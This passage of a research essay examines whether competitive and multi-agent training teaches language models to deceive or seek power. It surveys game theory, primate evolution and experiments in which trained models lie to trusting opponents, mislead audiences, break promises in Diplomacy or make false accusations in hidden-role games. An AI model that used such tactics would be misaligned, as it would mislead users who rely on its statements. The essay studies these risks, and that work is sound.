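which holds when δ is at least 1/6. A fairly small chance of meeting again can support honest promises. If everyone knows which round is the last, however, both will confess in it, so neither has a reason to deny in the round before, and cooperation unravels back to the start. Training games that end after one deal, with opponents who remember nothing, provide no such reason to keep a promise.

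Reputation can also make a lie more valuable. Crawford summarises a 1985 model by Sobel in which the listener doesn't know whether the speaker is a friend or an enemy. Friends always tell the truth, and enemies do too until the stakes are high enough, when they use up their reputation on one lie. Suppose an enemy faces four decisions worth 1 point each and then one worth 10. The enemy loses the value of a decision by telling the truth and gains it by lying successfully, but nobody listens after a lie. Lying at once earns 1 point. An enemy who waits has the same record as a friend over the first four decisions and loses 4 points, then gains 10 by lying on the last, for a total of 6.

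A player's record of honesty about small matters is therefore weak evidence that it will be honest about large ones, unless it gave up so much by being honest that an enemy would have lied then instead of waiting. Remembering past behaviour discourages players from lying casually, but it can also encourage them to build trust and save their lies for when more is at stake.

### What the theory predicts

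These results give different predictions for perfect opponents and exploitable ones. Models in training should usually start closer to the right-hand column, and an opponent that keeps learning may move them towards the middle one. The predictions concern what earns reward inside a game, not spillover to other tasks.

| Game | Against perfect opponents | Against opponents with weaknesses |
|---|---|---|
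| Two-player zero-sum, free talk | Lies and truth earn the same | Lies pay if listeners are credulous; truth pays if they expect lies |
| Two-player zero-sum, costly actions with hidden cards | Bluffing at a limited rate | More bluffing if opponents fold too often, less if they call too often |
| Partly shared interests, free talk | True but vague messages, or none that inform if interests differ too much | Exaggeration in the speaker's favour |
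| Fully shared interests | Honest messages between partners | Honest messages, adapted to what the partner can understand |
| Claims that listeners can check | Few lies; omissions if the speaker may lack evidence | More omissions, and lies when listeners fail to check |
| Hidden teams | Imitation of innocent players | False claims and accusations |
| Contest before a judge | False arguments fail if the judge or rival exposes them | False arguments that neither exposes |
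| Repeated play with memory | Promises hold if the future matters enough | Honesty over small stakes, then a lie over a large one |

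## What the evolution of social intelligence shows

Monkeys and apes mostly live in lasting groups, where the same animals meet every day, remember how each other behaved, and have some shared and some competing interests. They have in effect been playing repeated mixed-motive games for tens of millions of years. Many biologists think this made them intelligent, and Ngo assumes in his case against multi-agent training that it also made humans deceptive and hungry for power. Biologists have tested the claim about intelligence many times, with mixed results, but have hardly tested the claim about motives.

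### The Machiavellian intelligence hypothesis

Apes can solve hard reasoning problems in the laboratory, yet the psychologist Nicholas Humphrey could find nothing as difficult in their lives in the wild. The wild gorillas he watched for two months did little but eat, sleep and play. Chimpanzees fish for termites with probes, but they learn how by trial and error or by copying. In *The social function of intellect*, Humphrey (1976) proposed that the hard problems come from dealing with other animals, and that the chief role of creative intellect is "to hold society together". Each animal benefits from preserving its group, because the young learn from their elders how to feed themselves, but it also benefits from outmanoeuvring the other members. Because the others react, it has to think several moves ahead, as in chess.

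Humphrey described the result as a ratchet. If outwitting others leads to more offspring, any heritable trait that helps will spread. The average rival then becomes cleverer, and the next generation needs more intelligence to keep up. This is an autocurriculum that runs over generations. Humphrey expected the ratchet to stop when social disputes took up too much time, because an animal that socialises all morning must find food at least twice as efficiently in the afternoon. He also thought the comparison with chess was incomplete, because a chess player only wants to win, whereas social animals adopt one another's goals to some extent, which he called sympathy.

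Richard Byrne and Andrew Whiten collected this and related work in a 1988 book, *Machiavellian Intelligence*, which gave the hypothesis its name. *Machiavellian Intelligence retrospective* (Byrne, 2018) describes a young monkey that sees an adult eating good food and screams. Its mother, who outranks the adult, drives the adult away, leaving the food to the youngster. The hypothesis covers friendship and alliance as much as trickery. Monkeys groom unrelated animals that later help them in fights, and after two friends fight, one soon approaches the other in a friendly way.

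Hopper, van de Waal and Caldwell (2018), in *Celebrating the Continued Importance of “Machiavellian Intelligence” Thirty Years On*, call it a common misconception that the Machiavellian intelligence hypothesis is only about competition. They also distinguish the claim that social life improved social skills from the claim that it raised general intelligence. Only the second claim would give a developer reason to expect that training a model on games would make it better at mathematics.

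### Evidence from brains and behaviour

Humphrey's idea implies that more social species should be more intelligent, but biologists have no agreed way to measure either trait. Humphrey noticed two apparent exceptions: wolves, which seem more social than clever, and orangutans, which are clever but fairly solitary. Most researchers have used brain size as a proxy for intelligence and group size as a proxy for social complexity. Robin Dunbar compared 38 primate genera and found that those living in larger groups had a larger neocortex, the outer part of the brain, relative to the rest of the brain. *Both Diet and Sociality Affect Primate Brain-Size Evolution* (Grabowski, Kopperud and colleagues, 2022) lists his comparison among 17 earlier studies.

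Deception offers a more direct test, because primatologists have recorded it in the wild across all the main branches of the primates. *Neocortex size predicts deception rate in primates* (Byrne and Corp, 2004) compared these records with brain measurements, adjusting for how much researchers had studied each species. The comparison covered 18 species, according to *Machiavellian Monkeys* (Zimmer, 2004). Species with a larger neocortex deceived more often. Neither group size nor the size of the rest of the brain had a significant effect, so the result links deception to neocortex size more clearly than it links either one to life in large groups.

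*The dynamics of Machiavellian intelligence* (Gavrilets and Vose, 2006) uses a mathematical model to test whether the ratchet could work in principle. In the model, genes control brains that invent and learn strategies, and males use the strategies to compete for mates. Little changes at first. Then brain capacity and the number of strategies in circulation rise together, until the drawbacks of a large brain stop them. Significant cognitive abilities could evolve in 10,000 to 20,000 generations, or 250,000 to 500,000 years at 25 years per generation.

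Gavrilets and Vose assumed that clever strategies win mates, so their model shows that competition could have driven brain growth, not that it did. *Runaway brain‐culture coevolution as a reason for larger brains* uses the same model to argue that this process could start with almost any skill that is mentally demanding, learned from others and good for reproduction, such as toolmaking.

### Diet, ecology and cooperation

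In 2017 DeCasien, Williams and Higham studied a much larger sample of primates (144 species, according to Grabowski and colleagues) and corrected for the fact that related species resemble each other. Diet predicted brain size relative to body size better than social measures did. Fruit-eaters tended to have larger brains than leaf-eaters, perhaps because they must remember where the fruiting trees are. Evidence from birds is also divided. Hopper and colleagues describe one study of 61 woodpecker species in which those living in groups had smaller brains for their size, and another in which Australian magpies from larger groups did better on cognitive tests.

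The disagreement is partly about how to measure brains. Shultz and Dunbar (2022), in *Socioecological complexity in primate groups and its cognitive correlates*, reviewed 44 published analyses and found that social measures correlate with the absolute size of the brain and neocortex, while diet correlates with brain size relative to the body. Suppose two species have brains 20 per cent larger than expected for their body size. If the expected sizes are 10 and 100 grams, one has 2 extra grams of brain and the other has 20, but the relative measure treats them as equal. Byrne argues that relative size shows how much of its resources an animal devotes to its brain, and that the absolute number of neurons and connections is a better guide to what the brain can do.

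Grabowski and colleagues found effects of both diet and social life on brain size in 128 species, using a method that allows brains to lag behind a change in circumstances. Mating system, diet and group size together explained about a third of the variation that body size left unexplained. If a species moved from living mostly alone to living in groups where both sexes have several mates, and the difference lasted throughout the 73 million years of the family tree, its relative brain size would triple. Doubling group size was instead associated with a 2.7 per cent smaller brain over the same period, but this result came entirely from lemurs and their relatives. Grabowski and colleagues suspect that leaf-eaters have small brains because digesting leaves takes energy, which would make diet more a limit on brain size than a source of hard problems.

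Correlations across living species cannot establish what caused the human brain to grow. In *Inference of ecological and social drivers of human brain-size evolution*, González-Forero and Gardner (2018) instead calculated how large a brain and body would evolve under different mixtures of challenges, given the energy that brain tissue uses. The challenges were finding food alone, finding food together, competing as individuals and competing as groups. Brains and bodies reached human size when the mixture was 60 per cent ecological, 30 per cent cooperative and 10 per cent competition between groups. Competition between individuals, which Humphrey's ratchet depends on, was unimportant. The percentages depend on how the model converts each kind of challenge into energy gained, but the result is the most direct evidence against the view that rivalry made humans intelligent.

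Cooperation can also favour intelligence directly. *Cooperation and the evolution of intelligence* (McNally, Brown and Jackson, 2012) simulated populations of 50 small neural networks that played repeated social dilemmas for 50,000 generations. Each network could gain or lose neurons by mutation and was penalised for every neuron it had. In the prisoner's dilemma, two cooperators scored 6 each and two defectors 2 each, while a lone defector scored 7 and its partner 1. A network needed no neurons to always defect, but to cooperate only with cooperators it had to remember what its partner had done.

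Selection for more neurons was strongest while cooperation was spreading. Once networks that responded to their partners became common, others evolved to exploit them, including some that cooperated at first and then defected. Intelligence therefore grew through an arms race, but in the prisoner's dilemma this could happen only if some networks cooperated, because greater intelligence gave no advantage when everyone always defected.

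### The analogy to AI training

To turn this history into a warning about AI, one has to accept four premises:

1. Competition drove the growth of intelligence.
2. Competition also produced motives to deceive and dominate.
3. RL resembles natural selection in the respects that matter.
4. A model that already has human language and social knowledge still needs, or follows, the same route.

Competition probably contributed to primate intelligence, but the evidence does not separate its effect from that of the rest of social life, including allies and teachers. *Why are there so many explanations for primate brain evolution?* also objects that if living in a group mainly meant being exploited, primates should have preferred looser herds. Rivalry also poorly explains opponent modelling. Byrne points out that great apes show some understanding of what others know, yet several monkey species live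 in larger groups than any ape. Apes stand out for their skill in using tools and preparing food. He suggests that they learned to break down others' actions into steps in order to copy them, and that this also gave them a rough understanding of social behaviour.

Brain measurements cannot reveal motives, and the field records of deception mostly describe single incidents. Byrne notes that only some individuals deceive and that their tricks vary even within a species, which makes a genetic explanation unlikely. An animal with a good memory for social relationships can discover a trick by chance, notice that it worked and repeat it. On this account, primates evolved the ability to learn quickly and learn deception as one of many things, so the records provide little evidence of an inherited disposition to deceive.

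There is even less evidence about dominance. Hopper and colleagues describe Bobby, a 24-year-old male chimpanzee who made two youngsters press the buttons of a drinking fountain while he drank the juice that came out three metres away. Orangutan mothers have used their infants to fetch food and then taken it from them. Orangutans are among the least social apes, so this kind of exploitation may not require a history of intense group competition.

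Cooperation may encourage deceit more than rivalry does. In *Cooperation creates selection for tactical deception*, McNally and Jackson (2013) modelled a population in which most animals help only those that help them. Suppose an animal gains 1.5 from receiving help and loses 0.5 by giving it, so that two helpers gain 1 each. Suppose also that helpers mistakenly help one known cheat in five. An open cheat then averages 0.3. A cheat that successfully hides its cheating 80 per cent of the time receives help in 84 per cent of its encounters, because helpers also mistakenly help it in a fifth of the encounters where it is caught. If it loses 0.1 by hiding, it averages 1.5 × 0.84 − 0.1 = 1.16, which is more than the helpers gain. If hiding works only half the time, the cheat averages 0.8 and dies out.

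McNally and Jackson then compared 24 primate species, scoring each from 0 to 3 according to whether it forms coalitions, shares food and helps care for others' young. More cooperative species deceived more often, and neocortex size no longer had a significant effect after they controlled for cooperation. They call this only initial support because almost all the deception records are anecdotes. But if they are right, replacing competitive training with cooperative training would not remove the incentive to deceive, especially where partners trust each other and are bad at checking each other's behavior.

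Other pressures favour honesty. Whiten and Byrne (1988) observed that an animal that raises false alarms too often is likely to be found out and may lose others' help. In *Aggressive Mimicry and the Evolution of the Human Cognitive Niche*, Moser, Buckner and colleagues (2023) note that most communication within a species is honest for such reasons. One-off training games largely lack these pressures.

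Natural selection and RL both favour whatever succeeded, regardless of the motive behind it, but otherwise they have little in common. Natural selection works through random mutations in genes, which shape a brain only indirectly, and it keeps or discards whole animals. RL calculates how to change a network's weights and changes them directly. Selection also favours an extra neuron only if it adds more to fitness than it takes away, as in the simulation by McNally and colleagues. Developers fix a language model's size before RL begins, so competition cannot make it bigger, and a useless habit brings little penalty.

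Learning within an animal's lifetime resembles RL more closely than evolution does. A young monkey that screams and ends up with the food is more likely to scream the next time, without any evolved wish to deceive. Byrne thinks such tricks take only a few trials to learn. This comparison supports a narrower worry than the evolutionary one, that models will quickly learn deceptive tactics wherever those tactics are rewarded. We can't infer from it whether models would also use them in tasks that don't reward them.

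A language model gets much of its social intelligence from text, whereas evolution had to produce social intelligence from nothing. Ngo drew part of this contrast in *Eight claims about multi-agent AGI safety*, noting that humans developed language because it indirectly helped them reproduce, while developers trained GPT-3 on language directly. Humphrey thought that animals able to copy good techniques had less need to invent their own. By the same reasoning, a model trained on millions of human arguments, negotiations and betrayals does not need long competition to learn how people think.

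The deceptive monkeys in Byrne's account needed a large store of social knowledge and the ability to learn from a few examples. A language model has both before it plays its first game. Like CLR's argument about personas, this suggests that a short period of competition could be enough to teach a model to deceive.

Humphrey gives one reason to think that social habits can spread beyond dealings with people. People bargain with the weather through prayer and sacrifice, and a gambler who keeps losing on red keeps betting on it, as though the roulette wheel would eventually give in. He took these as signs that a mind built for dealing with other people was being misapplied to things. But his examples illustrate this spread without measuring it, and the habit they involve is expecting give and take, not lying.

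The analogy is therefore a reason to look for deception in models trained with other agents, particularly where partners are trusting and cheating is hard to detect. We can't use it to estimate how likely deception is, because human evolution happened only once, with competition and cooperation mixed throughout, and there is no equally intelligent but solitary species to compare with humans.

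## What models learn to do inside competitive tasks

Piche and colleagues found that language models trained on their own payoff in mixed-motive games reliably learned to take more for themselves. Whether the models also learned to lie depended on who they were talking to. The researchers used ordinary GRPO on three repeated games, each with two players and ten rounds, and added nothing to encourage cooperation.

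### Honest about the hand, greedy with the coins

The first game is the prisoner's dilemma with its name removed and its choices relabelled A and B, so that a model cannot simply recall the textbook answer. In the second, players divide hats, books and balls without talking, and each can see what every item is worth to the other. The third, Trust-and-Split, adds private information and conversation. Each round has four steps:

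1. Each player privately receives rock, paper or scissors. A coin is worth 10 points to the player whose hand wins and 1 point to the other.
2. Each player sends one message.
3. Both players ask for some of the ten coins at the same time. If they ask for more than ten in total, each gets a share in proportion to its request.
4. The game reveals both hands and both requests.

The players earn the most combined points if they report their hands honestly and leave all ten coins to whoever has the winning hand. That player scores 100 points and the other scores nothing, but each holds the winning hand half the time, so both average 50 points a round. If both always ask for all ten coins, they get five each, worth 50 points to the player with the winning hand and 5 to the other, and both average 27.5. The player with the losing hand gains 5 points by asking for everything, while its partner loses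 50.

Models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families ended up greedy in all three games. In the prisoner's dilemma, every model cooperated some of the time at first, then drifted towards constant defection. In the other two games, the Qwen models briefly did better than greedy play before becoming greedy, while the Llama and Gemma models went straight to greedy play. Agents dividing the hats, books and balls learned to bid the maximum for every item, including those the other player valued more.

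When Piche and colleagues rewarded each agent for the sum of both players' points in Trust-and-Split, the agents averaged 49.9 points a round, almost the maximum, so the presence of a partner does not by itself explain the failure to cooperate. In theory, a fixed number of rounds could explain it, because self-interested players who know which round is last will defect in that round and therefore in every earlier one. But Advantage Alignment, an algorithm that takes account of the other player's gains, reached cooperation in most runs of the same ten-round games.

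The greedy agents still told the truth about their hands. When a partner asks for all ten coins regardless of what it hears, lying earns the same reward as telling the truth, so training gave the models no incentive to change whatever habit of honesty they already had.

### A listener worth lying to

Piche and colleagues then trained Qwen-2.5-7B, a small open model, in the same game against a frozen GPT-OSS-120B, a much larger open model from OpenAI, which was set to low reasoning effort. The small model did badly at first, but after about 50 training steps its score began to climb and its opponent's began to fall.

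Conversations from these games show one way it did this. Suppose GPT-OSS holds rock, the small model holds scissors, and both hands are known. The small model says that scissors beat rock, that the coins are therefore worth more to it, and that GPT-OSS should ask for fewer. GPT-OSS accepts this, and its reasoning covers the arithmetic of the split but not whether the claim is true. If the lie persuades GPT-OSS to ask for no coins instead of ten, the small model gains 5 points and GPT-OSS loses 50. A single run against GPT-5 nano, a small commercial model, had the same result.

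The small model, the game and the reward were the same as in self-play, but the listener's request now depended on what it heard. Anyone who had checked only the self-play conversations would have found a selfish but truthful agent, and could easily have concluded that it was disposed to tell the truth. It may have been truthful only because nothing had yet rewarded it for lying. People who use an assistant are more like the frozen GPT-OSS than like a greedy copy of the model, since they act on what they are told and do not adapt each time the model is updated.

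The lie was also easy to catch because it was about the rules of rock-paper-scissors, not a hidden fact. It therefore fits the prediction that false claims are rewarded when the listener could check them but doesn't. If the listener had checked, this lie would have earned no reward, though other lies might have.

Piche and colleagues found the false claims by reading conversations and do not report how often they occurred before or after training. A model with 7 billion parameters may sometimes confuse the rules by accident, so without a starting rate it is unclear how much training added. The rise in the learner's score is better supported, with three runs against GPT-OSS, but it could have come partly from greedy requests that GPT-OSS accepted.

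### Winning over an audience

Training can reward a model for misleading an audience that believes what it reads, just as it can for misleading a trusting opponent. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to write sales pitches, election messages and social media posts. The model wrote two versions of each text from a real product description, candidate biography or news article. GPT-4o-mini then simulated twenty readers with different personal profiles, each of whom read both versions and chose one.

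The main training method was rejection fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate the version that most of the audience preferred and the other version is thrown away. A second method, text feedback, also trained the model to predict the audience's comments. The instructions told the models to stay truthful. El and Zou then had GPT-4o look for harmful content in what the models wrote about 1,024 new items for each task. The table gives the share of messages it flagged, in per cent:

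| Content flagged | Model | Before | Rejection fine-tuning | Text feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misrepresentation in sales | Qwen | 0.91 | 1.43 | 1.27 |
| | Llama | 2.28 | 2.41 | 2.60 |
| Disinformation in elections | Qwen | 5.70 | 6.97 | 7.23 |
| | Llama | 5.08 | 6.41 | 6.41 |
| Populism in elections | Qwen | 26.69 | 30.01 | 29.87 |
| | Llama | 23.02 | 24.45 | 24.97 |
| Disinformation in social media | Qwen | 1.66 | 3.97 | 4.79 |
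| | Llama | 7.78 | 6.64 | 5.53 |
| Unsafe encouragement in social media | Qwen | 1.60 | 1.69 | 1.86 |
| | Llama | 0.98 | 1.24 | 1.37 |

Most of the rates rose, but usually by less than 2 percentage points. The paper's most striking figure, a 188.6 per cent increase in Qwen's social media disinformation, is a rise from about 17 posts in 1,024 to about 49. Success and dishonesty often rose together, but not always. Llama's disinformation on the same task fell from 7.78 to 5.53 per cent, even though the audience preferred its posts after training to those from before. In sales, Qwen misrepresented products more often after rejection fine-tuning but won almost exactly half its comparisons with the untrained model.

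The results also depended on the simulated audience. When El and Zou described its members by age, income and similar traits instead of by biography, populism and misrepresentation still rose, but election disinformation did not change on average and unsafe encouragement fell slightly.

The simulated audience saw the two messages but not the source, so it could not penalize invented details. One trained model's pitch described a watch case as silicone, a detail that was not in the product description. El and Zou acknowledge that real people may know more and object. They also tested 925 pairs of Llama's sales pitches on people, who preferred the trained model's pitch 56.2 per cent of the time. This shows that the pitches had become more persuasive to people, but not that false claims were the reason.

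Some of the errors are hard to see as strategic. In one post about a bombing, the trained model reported 80 deaths when the article said at least 78, a change that seems unlikely to win readers. Training on popularity may have led the model to make more accidental errors as well as to distort facts for appeal, and GPT-4o's labels do not distinguish between the two.

The experiment involved little competition. The same model wrote both versions, and neither was a reply to the other, so the model had no opponent to predict or outwit. The setup was much like a company asking for two drafts and keeping the one its customers prefer. The experiment is good evidence that optimising for the approval of an audience that cannot check facts can make a model less honest. But a model trained alone to please human graders is also under that pressure, and El and Zou did not test a version in which the audience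 rated each message separately.

### One negotiation game with three rewards

An older experiment, *Efficacy of Language Model Self-Play in Non-Zero-Sum Games* (Liao, Tomlin and Klein, 2024), comes closest to a controlled comparison. It varied how competitive a game was and changed little else. The game was Deal or No Deal, in which two players divide five to seven items (books, hats and balls), and each player knows only what the items are worth to itself. The players talk, then submit private proposals, and score nothing unless the proposals are compatible.

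Each player's reward is *X* + λ*Y*, where *X* is the value of its own items to itself and *Y* is the value of the other player's items to that other player. Setting λ to 1 makes the game fully cooperative, 0 rewards each player only for its own items, and −1 makes the game zero-sum. GPT-3.5 played up to 500 games against itself in each of ten rounds, and after each round it learned to imitate the conversations that scored above average. GPT-4 counted messages that misstated an item's value, proposed something impossible or went back on an agreement.

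| λ | Average score in self-play | Inconsistent messages |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (cooperative) | 0.7 → 12.1 | 24% → 4% |
| 0 (partly competitive) | 0.4 → 5.8 | 27% → 6% |
| −1 (strictly competitive) | Always 0 | Not measured |

Self-play made the model more accurate even when each player was rewarded only for its own share. Liao and colleagues contrast this with a 2017 experiment by Lewis and colleagues on the same game, in which self-play made a much weaker language model lie more. Liao's group suggests that sending mostly honest messages can be a reasonable strategy when the players' interests only partly conflict.

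But the count mixes lies with mistakes, and GPT-3.5 made many mistakes. Before training, it reached a valid agreement in only 6.8 per cent of games, and it often failed because it invented items or lost track of its own values. The average score was so low that a single point was above average, so the first rounds of training mostly taught the model to finish a game. After training, it reached an agreement with a copy of itself in more than 90 per cent of games under both rewards. Liao and colleagues attribute almost all the improvement to this higher agreement rate and found little sign of better bargaining. The count could easily fall as the model made fewer mistakes, even if the small number of lies increased.

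The strictly competitive version would have been the most informative, but it failed. One player's gain was the other's loss, so the player who was behind did better by refusing the deal and scoring zero. Very few games therefore ended with a positive score to learn from, and Liao and colleagues had to add zero-score agreements to the training examples. The model learned to propose what the other player should receive instead of what it wanted for itself. Two copies that both made this mistake could still agree, but in early trials about 95 per cent of games with people ended without a deal. Liao and colleagues found no difference in honesty between cooperative and partly competitive training, but their experiment cannot show how full competition affects honesty.

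### Promises and hidden roles

Before any of these experiments, Meta's Diplomacy program Cicero had misled people in a competitive game, although its designers wanted it to be honest. In Diplomacy, seven players negotiate in private and then move at the same time. Cicero's dialogue model had learned from human games and wrote messages to match its planner's intended moves. The survey *AI Deception* (2023) describes a game in which Cicero, playing France, agreed with Germany to move against England and then offered to protect England. In other cases, a promise may have matched the planner's intended moves when Cicero made it, and Cicero broke it after the planner found a better move. The planner had learned partly by self-play, but the dialogue model had not, so Cicero is clearer evidence that planning to win can undermine efforts to keep messages honest than it is of what RL does to a language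 model.

Hidden-role games reward deception more openly, but training models with a reward for winning them has worked poorly. Zhang, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *Playing social deduction games with reinforcement fine-tuned large language models*, trained one player among frozen models, rotated it through the roles and gave it 1 point if its side won. In Werewolf, its average reward peaked at about 0.88 and then fell back to 0.38. In Avalon, where a few disguised players try to sabotage missions, it rose only from 0.23 to 0.39. A single win or loss gives little information about which of many statements helped, so a model can train on such a game for a long time without learning to deceive well.

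The exception was the Assassin in Avalon, who belongs to the disguised side and can win at the end by identifying one opponent, Merlin. Models trained only in this role improved steadily. They also said less and less, often just agreeing briefly during missions and focusing on the final guess. In theory, a hidden player whose claims others might test should play much like this, staying quiet and watching.

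Zhang and colleagues got more reliable results by rewarding influence directly. In One Night Werewolf, a short version of Werewolf, the Minion knows who the Werewolf is and wins if the Werewolf escapes. The trained Minion chose an innocent player and earned reward when the others voted for that player. Its success rose by 28.7 per cent with a DeepSeek model and 11.8 per cent with Qwen2.5-7B, but by less than 6 per cent with three others. The Werewolf's side also won more often with every model. These gains are not surprising, because the Minion was rewarded for getting an innocent player voted out. Zhang and colleagues did not count how many of the Minion's statements were false.

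In He and colleagues' games, training changed how the hidden players deceived more than how much they deceived. These players shifted towards accusations that nobody could disprove, so a count of false statements can miss the change.

The players trying to uncover deception also improved. When Zhang and colleagues gave Qwen2.5-7B partial records of Avalon games and rewarded it for working out each player's side, its accuracy rose from about 55 to 78 per cent. In Werewolf, its score for identifying the wolves after three days of discussion rose from about 0.34 to 0.75, where 1 is perfect. Both tasks had a known answer. In the Avalon task, the model read a finished record and had no opponent, which suggests that opponent modelling does not require competitive training.

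Zhang and colleagues then trained all the villagers together, rewarding them for identifying roles correctly and for steering votes towards wolves. These villagers won 72 to 96 per cent of nine-player games against nine different models playing the wolves. Zhang and colleagues warn that the ability to sway a group's decision could also be used for manipulation, and that rewarding persuasion alone may make a model more influential without making what it says any truer.

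### Deception without rivals and without training

Agents also learn to deceive or seek power when they train alone. Pan and colleagues' 2023 MACHIAVELLI benchmark puts a single agent through 134 text adventure games and records when its character lies, harms others or gains power. They found some tension between scoring well and behaving ethically, even though the agent faced fixed stories and no learning opponent. In Google DeepMind's debate experiment, the solver trained alone learned to impersonate its judge, and adding an opponent prevented this. Training alone is therefore one baseline to compare the results above against.

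A second baseline is the rate of deception in models before RL, which is high. *Do Language Models Deceive?* reports that language models bidding in simulated art auctions used deceptive tactics, such as pretending not to want a painting, in 44 per cent of competitive interactions without being told to. If a model already behaves like this before RL, finding the same behaviour afterwards doesn't show that RL caused it.

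Shared goals do not make untrained agents honest either. Shi, Zhang and colleagues, in *What Game-Theoretic Benchmarks Miss*, put GPT-5.4 agents in a simulation where they gathered resources for a settlement and could talk freely. Their instructions did not mention deception or strategy. When all the agents had compatible goals, 28.65 per cent of their messages were deceptive, compared with 21.65 per cent when their goals competed and 19.31 per cent when the group was mixed. Fabrication became more common as the settlement ran short of supplies, and was two to seven times as frequent late in the game as early on.

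This apparent evidence against the view that competition breeds deception depends on counting messages, and the competitive agents talked less. The order reversed when Shi and colleagues looked at whether agents had planned their deception in advance, with about 80 per cent of deceptive rounds premeditated among competitive agents and about 19 per cent among aligned ones. Most planned deception consisted of withholding information, which checking each message for falsehoods would miss. Aligned agents may have misled their partners more often through haste and competitive agents more often on purpose, although the evidence for intent comes from the agents' own written plans.

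The payoffs of a game can also matter more than which model plays it. In *The Structure of Deception* (Shi, 2026), groups of five agents without further training wrote a private plan, announced a move and then made one in each of ten rounds. Claude Opus 4.6 never broke an announced commitment in one game and broke 61.9 per cent of them in another. Llama 4 Maverick's rate ranged from 10.2 to 98.6 per cent across games. If a study trains a model on a single game, the rate of deception it reports could mostly reflect the game.

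In one of these games, which closely resembles the experiments on trained agents, diners split a restaurant bill equally, so each gains by ordering the expensive meal whatever the others order. When Claude and GPT-5.2 played together, both at first announced the cheap meal and ordered the expensive one about nine times in ten. By the fourth round, they honestly announced the expensive meal and still ordered it. This is the same combination of greed and honesty that the agents in Trust-and-Split reached, but it emerged without any change to the models' weights.

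Llama, by contrast, acted as if announcements were promises. A single Llama agent among four Claudes averaged 0.02 points a round while the Claudes averaged 2.62, and the gap did not close in ten rounds. As with GPT-OSS, lying raised scores because another agent kept believing the lies. Shi also found that exploited agents reported growing trust in the models exploiting them, so asking an agent whether it trusts its partners is not a useful safeguard.

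### Taking more than the task requires

Evidence on power-seeking is weaker than evidence on deception, because almost all the taking in these studies is taking that the game rewards.

The competitive agents in the settlement simulation came closer, because they hoarded resources instead of sharing them. But Shi and colleagues gave the agents their goals through instructions, and hoarding is useful to an agent with a competitive goal. The cartels that Claude formed in a simulated business contest are equally hard to interpret. Forming a cartel is a way to control a market, which is a kind of power, but it also helps a competitor earn more money, which was the aim of the contest. Anthropic blamed the cartels on training that was not simply practice at beating a rival.

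A better test would let agents acquire something that has no value for winning. Trust-and-Split, for example, could offer players control over the rules of later rounds they will not play, or access to their partner's private notes after the last round. A model that had learned only to maximise its score would have no reason to choose either. Nobody has reported running such a test on a model before and after competitive training.

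### The comparison still missing

None of these studies trains the same model for the same amount of time with and without a rival and counts its lies in both cases. Piche and colleagues changed the opponent but did not count lies. Liao and colleagues counted inconsistencies only in games that were not fully competitive. El and Zou had no version without a contest, and the experiments on untrained models cannot show what training does.

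Trust-and-Split could supply the missing comparison. Researchers would start four copies of one model and reward each for its own points only:

| What the copy trains with | What it could learn |
|---|---|
| A copy of itself that is also learning | Whatever pays as both players adapt |
| A frozen model that tends to believe it | To exploit trust |
| A program that always asks for all ten coins | Greed, with no reward for lying |
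| No partner, only a program that asks which hand won and pays according to the answer | To mislead a trusting check |

The truth would be known in every conversation, so a program could count false statements about the hands and the rules before and after training. If lying grew as much with the trusting program as with the trusting partner, the cause would be unchecked claims rather than rivalry, but if it grew clearly more with the partner, competition would have added to it. Each setup would need several runs, since two of the eight Advantage Alignment runs in Piche and colleagues' version of the game ended in greed while the other six cooperated. The models would also need to know the rules of rock-paper-scissors reliably before training. Otherwise, an early mistake could be counted as a lie, and a later, more competent lie as an improvement.

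## Whether habits learned in games appear outside them

In the most direct test so far, He and colleagues trained a small model to win hidden-role games, then had it play an assistant with a reason to hide bad news. After training, the model told fewer outright lies but concealed and dodged more. Its rate of truthful answers did not clearly change while it was rewarded for winning.

### An assistant with something to hide

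The model, Qwen3-4B, first imitated winning turns by three stronger models, GPT-5-mini, GPT-4o and Gemma-3-27B. RL then rewarded it for winning at Werewolf and at two games about secret words, Undercover and Insider. It played both as a hidden player and as a player trying to find the hidden ones.

At each stage, Claude Sonnet 5.5 labelled what the model said in 720 test games, half of them from games it had not trained on. The labeller did not know which stage a speech came from. These are percentages of the hidden players' speeches:

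| Hidden player's speech | Untrained | After imitation | After 180 RL updates | After 240 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuses a player it knows is innocent | 17 | 22 | 34 | 40 |
| States a game fact it knows is false | 20 | 13 | 8 | 7 |
| Feigns agreement, praise or thanks | 7 | 10 | 6 | 3 |

These players replaced lies that the game's record could refute with accusations it could not refute, made against people they knew were innocent. Those accusations are also lies, so the players did not become more honest. The figures for false facts also leave out Undercover, where a hidden player has a different word from most of the others and can blend in by describing the others' word. After 180 updates, half of the hidden players' speeches in that game copied the others' descriptions.

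For the test outside the games, He and colleagues used *AI-LieDar* (2024), a set of 60 scenarios in which being useful conflicts with being truthful. In one of them, the assistant is selling a product with a faulty zip. GPT-6-Luna played the human and judged the answers in 290 conversations per stage:

| Stage | Truthful (%) | Partial lie (%) | Outright falsehood (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 15.5 | 22.4 | 62.1 |
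| After imitation | 26.2 | 27.2 | 46.6 |
| After 180 RL updates | 20.8 | 39.1 | 40.1 |
| After 240 RL updates | 23.9 | 45.3 | 30.8 |

About half the drop in false statements came from imitation, before the model was rewarded for winning. The untrained model told the customer there were no known issues, while the imitating model disclosed the problem with the zip in a reply about half as long. It may just have picked up the style of GPT-5-mini and GPT-4o, which it could have learned from text unrelated to games.

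The change during RL is more interesting because it matches what happened inside the games, where the model also replaced claims that someone could refute with vaguer ones. But the model may conceal more simply because it says less. After RL, it took no action on about 4 per cent of its turns, compared with 0.1 per cent before. The figures after 240 updates also come from an overtrained model, whose win rate on unfamiliar games had fallen from 54.4 to 44.7 per cent, although a smaller shift was already present after 180 updates.

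The test was too small to show that honesty held steady. Truthful answers fell from 26.2 to 20.8 per cent over the first 180 updates. Treating the two sets of conversations as independent gives a 95 per cent interval for the change that runs from a fall of about 12 points to a rise of about 1.5. The figures also come from a single training run, and other runs might differ.

The most serious gap is the lack of a control. He and colleagues did not give another copy of the model the same amount of RL on a cooperative game or on tasks it did alone, so the change can't be attributed to competition. Their model also practised honesty. When it played the Seer, Werewolf's detective, the share of its speeches that disclosed what it had learned rose from 35 to 63 per cent. What it learned from playing the two sides may have partly cancelled out when it acted as a shop assistant.

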